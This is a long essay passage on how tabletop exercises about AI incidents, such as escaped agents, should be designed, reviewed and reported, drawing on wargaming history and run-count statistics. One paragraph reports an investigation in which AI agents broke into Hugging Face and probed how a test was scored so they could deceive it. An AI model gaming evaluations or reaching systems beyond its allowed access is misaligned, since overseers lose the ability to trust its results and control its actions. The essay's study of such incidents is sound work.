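The simplest way to avoid most of these hazards is to publish nothing. In 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from governments and companies for a four-hour exercise about an attack involving a critical AI system, and kept the scenario secret. RAND publishes its AI scenarios and Johns Hopkins livestreamed one, so Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* overstates the case when it calls secrecy standard practice for any tabletop exercise. Secrecy probably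 helped the companies speak freely about current threats.

The lessons from that exercise were due to inform a public playbook for AI security incidents. A company reading such a playbook cannot tell whether the players came up with a recommendation themselves or the scenario made it almost inevitable, as it did with the demand for attribution in Robot Insurgency. Someone outside the organising team has to see the scenario to judge that.

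The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what outsiders can add to a developer's own analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The investigators told Forlini that the agents could already produce an answer for any task and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in August and credited the outside assessment with informing its analysis.

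The review also covered only dates up to 13 July, so the investigators could say a good deal about the agents but much less about the following week, when OpenAI had not yet realised what had happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to have much broader access in serious cases, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products, and a company's own report is unlikely to persuade anyone who suspects that.

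Wijk and colleagues also show a useful way to handle secrets. Near the top of their report, they state that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can then tell whether the argument depends on the redacted information without seeing it.

A tabletop exercise needs a much smaller review. Penhallow asks a crisis planner from another industry to spend a day with the starting-state sheet, the rulings log and the restricted annex. The planner then writes a short statement for the public report on whether anything in the annex would change the report's conclusions. This exposes the annex to one more reader, and a reviewer Penhallow chooses and pays may be lenient. The board therefore agrees beforehand to print the statement as written, and to remove a passage only if the specialist who checked the documents for usable detail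 confirms that it would help an attacker.

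## What the results can justify

Penhallow's two sessions will leave a record of decisions, reasons and rulings, and the board will want to know what to do about it. The board will need to judge each conclusion separately, because the same afternoon of play might be good evidence that the company cannot reach its customers quickly without being evidence that its agents are likely to escape.

### Real behaviour in a simulated world

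Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, treats knowledge as valid if it matches the world closely enough to help somebody solve a problem. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, and a navy can estimate the odds of finding a submarine. War seldom allows such calculations, because nobody knows all the factors that matter or what the enemy will choose. Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, thinks games suit such problems but produce knowledge as loose as the problems. A game can indicate possibilities and some links between cause and effect, but it can also produce what Rubel calls "valid-looking garbage", and somebody still has to judge whether its findings hold outside the game.

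Rubel's examples vary a great deal in strength. In a homeland security game, a state's emergency managers learned that they had to request federal help formally after a disaster, rather than wait for it to arrive. This knowledge was "not in the least conditional", because the rule was real and would have applied in any scenario. In the college's Global game of 2000, players who made decisions very fast won decisively, and the organisers concluded that fast, networked command was very beneficial. Rubel, who had watched the game, considered that conclusion invalid because its directors had pressed the small control-team cell playing the national leadership to decide quickly and aggressively. A real government would probably have taken longer.

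The emergency managers discovered something real that the game happened to expose, whereas the victory depended on something the organisers had simulated. Rubel applies the same distinction to military headquarters. Staff in a game really do send and misread messages, so an analyst can treat their communication as experimental data, but the ships they command exist only in the rules. At Penhallow, the four players really will hunt for the recovery plan and argue about what it means, whereas the outcome at the hosting firm was simulated, since the agents stopped because somebody rolled 34 against odds of 80%.

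People behave differently in a game than they would in a real event. Rubel finds that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in a war, because nobody will die, no subordinate is shouting at them, and the game's world ends after the last move. In Cold War games, Blue players often lost their amphibious ships by leaving them in exposed positions. Penhallow's group could likewise find it easy to cut off 900 customers at a quarter to five, knowing that everybody goes home at five.

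The organisers' choices can also decide the result. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes the political and military games that RAND's mathematicians and social scientists developed in the early 1950s to understand nuclear weapons. The mathematicians launched nuclear weapons quickly, while the social scientists held back. Both the players and the games differed, so the contrast alone can't show which was responsible. But a reader who saw only one group's results would have drawn a lesson about nuclear crises that the other group's results contradicted.

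### Levine, Schelling and Jones

A decade later, RAND staff were arguing about the value of such results. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated drafts on crisis games by internal mail in 1964, and Levine republished them in 1991 because he believed the issues were still current.

In the exchange published as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991), Levine worries that playing through one plausible scenario will make it feel more probable than all the scenarios nobody played. The history in a game is "ersatz", and so are the people, because players differ from the officials they imitate. Levine therefore doubts that games are even a good source of hypotheses. Levine also predicts a substantial chance that people will read a game result as a confirmed policy conclusion if a report words it like one.

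Jones's reply about invented history was that a designer can start from current events and add only future equipment, because old quarrels tend to last. Jones's examples were the Arab-Israeli and Cyprus disputes, both of which continue more than sixty years later. Jones claimed only that this was a better way to plan for the future than refighting the last war. The argument is weaker for runaway AI agents, which have much less history to extrapolate from.

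Schelling defends games by comparing a scenario to a drawing with a face hidden in it. The person who drew the face can't tell how hard it is to find, and has to show the drawing to somebody else. Penhallow's designers have the same problem with the payroll company. They know the agents are there, so they can't judge whether a sensible group would think to ask the hosting firm who else might be affected. If neither group asks, the designers have learned something they could hardly have worked out without running the game. Similarly, Schelling wrote in a 1987 essay that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him," a line that a 2020 post on the *Conversable Economist* blog uses for its title.

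This is a good reason to play games, but it doesn't address Levine's worry about readers. A group's failure to spot the payroll company shows that people can miss it. A careless writer could claim that companies *will* miss it, or that payroll companies are a likely target, but the game supports neither claim.

### How games fail, and who gains

Rubel had drafted a list of five ways people misuse wargames. Stephen Downes-Martin expanded it fourfold, and after further discussion the group had 21 failure modes. Weuve and colleagues then grew dissatisfied with the method, which amounted to remembering games that had gone badly, and switched to checking each part of a game in turn: objectives, scenario, database, models, rules, infrastructure, participants, analysis, culture and audience. This catches mundane failures that people are unlikely to recall, such as a room where the players can't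 hear the facilitator.

Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, provided that a game can realistically meet them. One of their example objectives is winning support for a military doctrine. A game could do that without anyone learning anything true, so a healthy game isn't necessarily a valid one. They acknowledge part of the problem, warning that a healthy game can still have "noxious side effects".

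In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) examine "malign" games, which deceive decision-makers. Their report draws on the experience of 17 practitioners at a workshop, so it can describe how such games work but not how common they are. They borrow three risk factors from research on scientific fraud: believing you already know the answer, being under career pressure, and working in a field where nobody expects exact replication. Wargaming has all three, though as they point out, risk factors don't prove that anybody has cheated. Many people who distort games sincerely believe they are right and want to keep contrary results from getting in the way.

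Their remedies include letting Blue lose, having an independent board review everything from the assumptions to the analysis, and barring the sponsor from playing Blue or adjudicating. The sponsor can play Red, which gives it a reason to look for flaws in its own ideas. Their working definition of validity is weaker than these remedies because it includes the sponsor's acceptance of the game as valid. They call the definition insufficient, but a sponsor's acceptance is no evidence at all if the sponsor wanted a particular result.

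Penhallow can't follow the rule about sponsors exactly. Its board commissioned the game, and its chief executive, who answers to the board, has to play Blue because nobody else may switch off the service. The rule makes most sense when a sponsor is promoting a plan and wants it to win. Penhallow wants to study its own leaders, so it can't replace them with other players. The chief executive can play, but should have no say in the rulings or the wording of the report.

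Sponsors can also ignore a result. Rubel calls the findings that are easiest to dismiss "whispers". In the 1920s and 1930s, Naval War College games repeatedly suggested that the US Navy would need island bases on the way to the Philippines, yet the Navy took many years to fully abandon the idea of sailing there directly from Pearl Harbor. Rubel defends the Japanese umpires who restored a sunken carrier in a wargame before Midway, because a freak dice roll had sunk it. Rubel locates the real failure in the planners' inaction after somebody asked what would happen if American carriers were waiting in ambush. However, Rubel's source is the memoir of Mitsuo Fuchida, whose account of the battle itself has been discredited.

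Contractors hope for another contract, which gives them a particular reason not to press an unwelcome finding. Rubel wants sponsors to hear results directly from the people who ran the game, before the sponsors' own staff can soften them. At Penhallow, the lead organiser would present to the board using slides that the head of security had not edited.

### Testing a hypothesis with 115 teams

Many practitioners hold that games can suggest hypotheses but cannot test them. In *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, Murphy (2017) calls the blanket version of this view "hopelessly naïve". Rubel had argued that counting similar events across different games is "intellectually unsupportable", because the games have different purposes and players do things they would never do in reality. Murphy replies that these objections would also rule out case studies and much of behavioural science, and that any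 test only supplies evidence, which people combine with other evidence.

Rubel and Murphy disagree less than it seems. Rubel accepts that simple games, run many times, have produced valid statistics. Murphy is right that no special rule excludes games from science, but researchers who compare case studies try to show that the cases are comparable, and few wargamers do. RAND made an early attempt at this with a simulation whose designers could change key variables and rerun the game (Niblack and Kanter, *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, 1990).

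The International Crisis Wargame, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, shows what a serious test involves. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more violent scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a way to attack the computer systems that controlled the enemy's nuclear weapons. Some learned that the enemy had an exploit against their own systems.

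| Condition | Has an exploit | Is vulnerable | Teams using nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | Yes | No | 21% |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | No | Yes | 0% |
| Control | No | No | 0% |

No team with only the vulnerability used its weapons, and many players on those teams said the weakness had made them more cautious. Teams with an exploit, by contrast, planned bolder attacks on the enemy's forces. If fear of losing control of their weapons pushes countries to strike first, the vulnerable teams should have been the quickest to use theirs.

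The design removed several other explanations. Every team got two handouts, even if one was only a notice that the team had no exploit, so no team acted differently just because it got an extra handout. Teams had no opponent or adjudicator, and nothing they did in the first scenario affected the second, so two teams in the same condition faced the same situation.

The results are strong evidence that the exploit matters, at least for these players and this scenario. If the teams divided evenly, each condition had about 28, so the 21% in the exploit-only condition is six teams and the 11% in the "both" condition is three. If the exploit made no difference, chance would put six uses among the exploit-only teams and none in the control condition about 1% of the time. For the three uses in the "both" condition, the figure is about 12%, which is too high to rule out luck. But combining the conditions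 gives nine uses among 56 teams with an exploit and none among 56 without, which chance would produce about once in 700 tries.

The percentages are not forecasts. The researchers deliberately gave teams a far more powerful exploit than they thought likely to exist, and the handout said it had a "high probability of success", so some of the players' confidence in it came from the design. But the handout about the vulnerability used nearly identical wording, so the wording cannot explain why players trusted their own exploit while playing down the enemy's. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit even included one in their plans for the second scenario. This made the conditions less distinct, but it is also fairly good evidence of overconfidence.

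The lack of an opponent is another limit, and it matters more for aftermath games. A team that launched a nuclear weapon never had to deal with the other side's response. The researchers gave up the back-and-forth that Schelling valued so they could compare teams cleanly, and a designer with a small budget usually has to make the same choice.

### What four runs can show

Few games have close to 115 teams. League and Dawson write that most of the supposedly analytic wargames they have reviewed had too few control runs and did not properly quantify statistical significance. They attribute this to real resource constraints, and add that other sciences would not accept it.

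The cost of having few runs is easy to calculate. Suppose that one group in five would raise a certain concern. The chance that a single group doesn't raise it is 0.8, so the chance that it comes up at least once in n runs is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

For four runs this gives 59%, and for ten runs 89%. A four-run series therefore has a 41% chance of missing the concern altogether.

The calculation also works in reverse, to show how common an action could be given the results of four runs. If no group takes the action, one convention is to find the highest rate at which four runs in a row without it would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 gives 53%, the 95% upper bound. If all four groups take the action, the same reasoning gives a 95% lower bound of 47%.

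| Runs | Chance of seeing a concern that 20% of groups would raise | Highest plausible rate if no group did it | Lowest plausible rate if every group did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 78% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 53% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 10% | 90% |

All four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted better attribution, but four out of four is still compatible with fewer than half of such groups wanting it. The scenario had also prompted them. "No group considered asking for help abroad" would likewise be a very weak finding from four runs.

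Comparing two plans takes even more runs. Suppose 30% of groups switch off a service under one rule and 60% under another, which most managers would consider a large difference. An experiment would need about 42 groups under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Penhallow has one group for each version of its game, far fewer than this comparison needs.

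These sums count groups, because the people in a group hear one another. If Penhallow's chief executive says "We're switching it off" and three colleagues nod, the observers have seen one decision, not four. For the same reason, the International Crisis Wargame yields 115 team decisions, not 580. Private surveys of individual players contain somewhat more information, and a standard formula gives a rough idea of how much:

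effective number = players ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the average number of players in a group, and r measures how alike members of the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). Robot Insurgency had 50 players in four groups, so m is 12.5. If r were 0.5, those 50 players would provide about as much evidence as seven independent people. Reporting that "80% of players agreed" without mentioning the groups makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

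The table also depends on every run being the same game. If the organisers add a line about hospitals after the second run, and hospitals come up only in the third and fourth, they can't tell whether the line or the players made the difference. Rubel gives the example of two naval games in which several ships of a new type sink. In one of them, the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how headquarters handled the reports. Anyone who didn't know that might take the losses across both games as evidence of a weakness in the ship.

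Varying a game between runs can help show whether a result is robust. The Sigma games, which American officials played from 1962 to 1967, repeatedly predicted that bombing campaigns in Vietnam would lead to a costly quagmire, even though the organisers changed the scenarios, rules and players, as War on the Rocks recounts. Because the warning recurred despite these changes, it probably didn't depend on a quirk of one design. It could still reflect assumptions that everybody shared, and historians may remember Sigma mainly because it was right. (There is little evidence that it changed any major decision.) An organiser who wants to test robustness should vary the scenario on purpose and record each change. Small, unrecorded improvements between runs allow neither a clean comparison nor a test of robustness.

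### Conditional and total risk

Even a perfect series of aftermath games would leave out half of what a board needs to set a budget. For one kind of breach,

expected loss = P(breach) × expected loss given a breach

An aftermath game can inform only the second factor. Suppose a bank estimates from its games that a new response plan would cut the loss per breach from £100 million to £60 million. At a 1% chance of a breach each year, the plan is worth £0.4 million a year (0.01 × £40 million). At 20%, it is worth £8 million. The game is the same in both cases, so the bank can't use it to work out which probability is right.

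The bank can still make progress without an exact probability. If the plan costs £2 million a year, it pays for itself when the annual chance of a breach is above 5% (2 ÷ 40). The bank's security staff and insurers can more easily judge whether the chance is above 5% than estimate it exactly.

An aftermath game also draws attention away from prevention. At a 20% chance of a breach, the expected loss is £20 million. The response plan lowers this to £12 million, while a measure that halved the chance of a breach would lower it to £10 million. After a day inside the crisis, the bank's directors will find the response plan's benefits much easier to imagine. With both measures, the expected loss is £6 million, a saving of £14 million rather than the £18 million reached by adding the two savings together.

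The £40 million figure is also suspect. If it came from an adjudicator's rulings, it is partly the adjudicator's own estimate of how well the plan works.

### Five claims and the support they need

Most conclusions in after-action reports are claims of one of five kinds, which appear here in order of how much support they need.

| Claim | Example from Penhallow | Evidence needed beyond the game |
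|---|---|---|
| A gap exists | Nobody but the chief executive can order a shutdown | The contract, policy or system that confirms it |
| A response is feasible | The service can restart in six hours | A timed trial on a test system, or a promise from whoever has to cooperate |
| One plan beats another | Switching off early does less harm than waiting | Many groups, random assignment, and data on harm that don't come from the adjudicator |
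| Players will act this way | The crisis group will warn the hospitals first | Repeated sessions with the people who would really be on duty, and their conduct in past incidents |
| The event is likely | Agents will escape in the next year | Records of incidents, tests of the agents and their limits, and forecasts with a track record |

Reporting a gap requires the least evidence because one example is enough, and somebody can usually check it quickly after the game. The state emergency managers in Rubel's example only had to look up the rule. The designers should first make sure they didn't write the gap into the scenario themselves.

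It is easy to wrongly conclude from a game that a response is feasible, because the facilitator can let players complete instantly what would take a company a month. Even a written plan can be wrong, as Penhallow's was about restart time.

Predicting how people will behave in a real incident needs more support than comparing plans, because some distortions cancel out in a fair comparison. If players are a little too bold because no real customers are involved, the groups under both plans will be too bold, and the difference between them may still hold. A prediction based on the same games would overstate how boldly people will act.

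At most, a wargame can expose a weakness that investigators then find in the real world. Its results can't support a claim that an event is likely, however many times people play it.

### Two claims put to the test

Suppose the draft of Penhallow's after-action report includes the sentence, "In an incident, Penhallow will warn the hospitals before it switches off the service." This seems to be the best-supported sentence in the report, because both groups warned the hospitals first and both said afterwards that they would have done the same against agents with other goals.

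This claim, though, predicts behaviour from only two runs. When something happens in two runs out of two, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 22%. The answers about other adversaries don't count as extra runs. The briefing had also told both groups that two of the 900 customers were hospitals that order medicines through the service, so the designers had already pointed out something the groups might have missed.

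So the designers check what would happen without the circle. They ask a duty manager to use the company's own records to find the customers whom a shutdown would hurt most. The search takes two hours because the records list what each customer pays but not what it uses the agents for. They change the report to read, "Both groups warned the hospitals first once they knew about them. Penhallow has no quick way of finding such customers." The duty manager has confirmed this gap, and the board can have somebody compile a list by Friday, whereas the original sentence would have reassured the board without leading to any change.

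The same test applies to a claim about budgets. Rubel describes a joint war game showing that none of the American armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an aggressive airborne assault early in a particular scenario. Rubel calls this "usable intelligence" that could alter budgets. The claim that this gap exists is probably sound, because analysts can count the aircraft and weapons and compare them with what the assault requires.

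"Congress should therefore pay for more of them" is a much larger claim. The gap exists only under one plan, and commanders might close it without spending anything by starting the assault a week later. Justifying the spending requires evidence that the later assault would be worse, that a war of this kind is likely enough to matter, and that the same money would not do more good elsewhere. The game's results don't establish any of these. It would also help to know whether the service that sponsored the game flies the aircraft.

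A vivid game may persuade people who never ask these questions. PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, says the experience of playing makes games compelling evidence for policymakers facing rare or unexpected events. But how a game feels has little to do with how well it supports a conclusion. An AI company that takes its "day after" exercise to Congress could fairly use it to show that nobody has agreed which official to call. If the company also argues that its preferred law would prevent a catastrophe, a legislator should ask for evidence from outside the exercise.

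### What to report

Readers can make these checks only if the report includes the necessary material. In a Hoover Institution interview, Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the International Crisis Wargame, says that an academic journal required her to publish the full design and data so that others could replicate the work. She says this generally doesn't happen in the Department of Defense. Publication also lets people catch small errors. The archive's catalogue entry, *International Crisis Stability War Game*, lists three to five players per team, while the journal article lists four to six. The 115 teams had 580 players, an average of slightly more than five, so the catalogue's range must be wrong for at least one team.

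Penhallow's designers put the following table at the front of their report.

| What to report | Penhallow's entry |
|---|---|
| The question, and who asked it | Whom would we tell, in what order, and when would we switch off the service? The board asked. The chief executive, who answers to the board, played Blue. |
| Groups and players | Two groups of four: the crisis group and its deputies. One session each. |
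| The starting state, including hidden facts | In full, except for details in the restricted annex. |
| Every difference between sessions | The crisis group knew that no person was directing the agents. The deputies did not. A real phone call also interrupted the deputies for 20 minutes. |
| Limits on Red | No moves before two o'clock, so the game shows nothing about a more active adversary that morning. |
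| Rulings that could have gone the other way | The payroll company's refusal to disconnect its machines. The log gives the odds and the roll. |
| Results for each group, including what nobody did | Neither group asked the hosting firm who else might be affected. |
| Which ideas the organisers prompted | The briefing mentioned the hospitals. The deputies suggested a second person with authority to order a shutdown, and nothing in the briefing had. |
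| Each conclusion, its kind, and the outside check | Gap: no quick way to find customers whom a shutdown would hurt most. A duty manager tried, and took two hours. |
| What the game cannot support | How likely agents are to escape, how real ones would behave, and whether the head of security's report changed the decision. |
| What the report leaves out, and who has seen it | Telephone numbers and recovery times. The outside planner has read them, and the planner's statement follows this table. |
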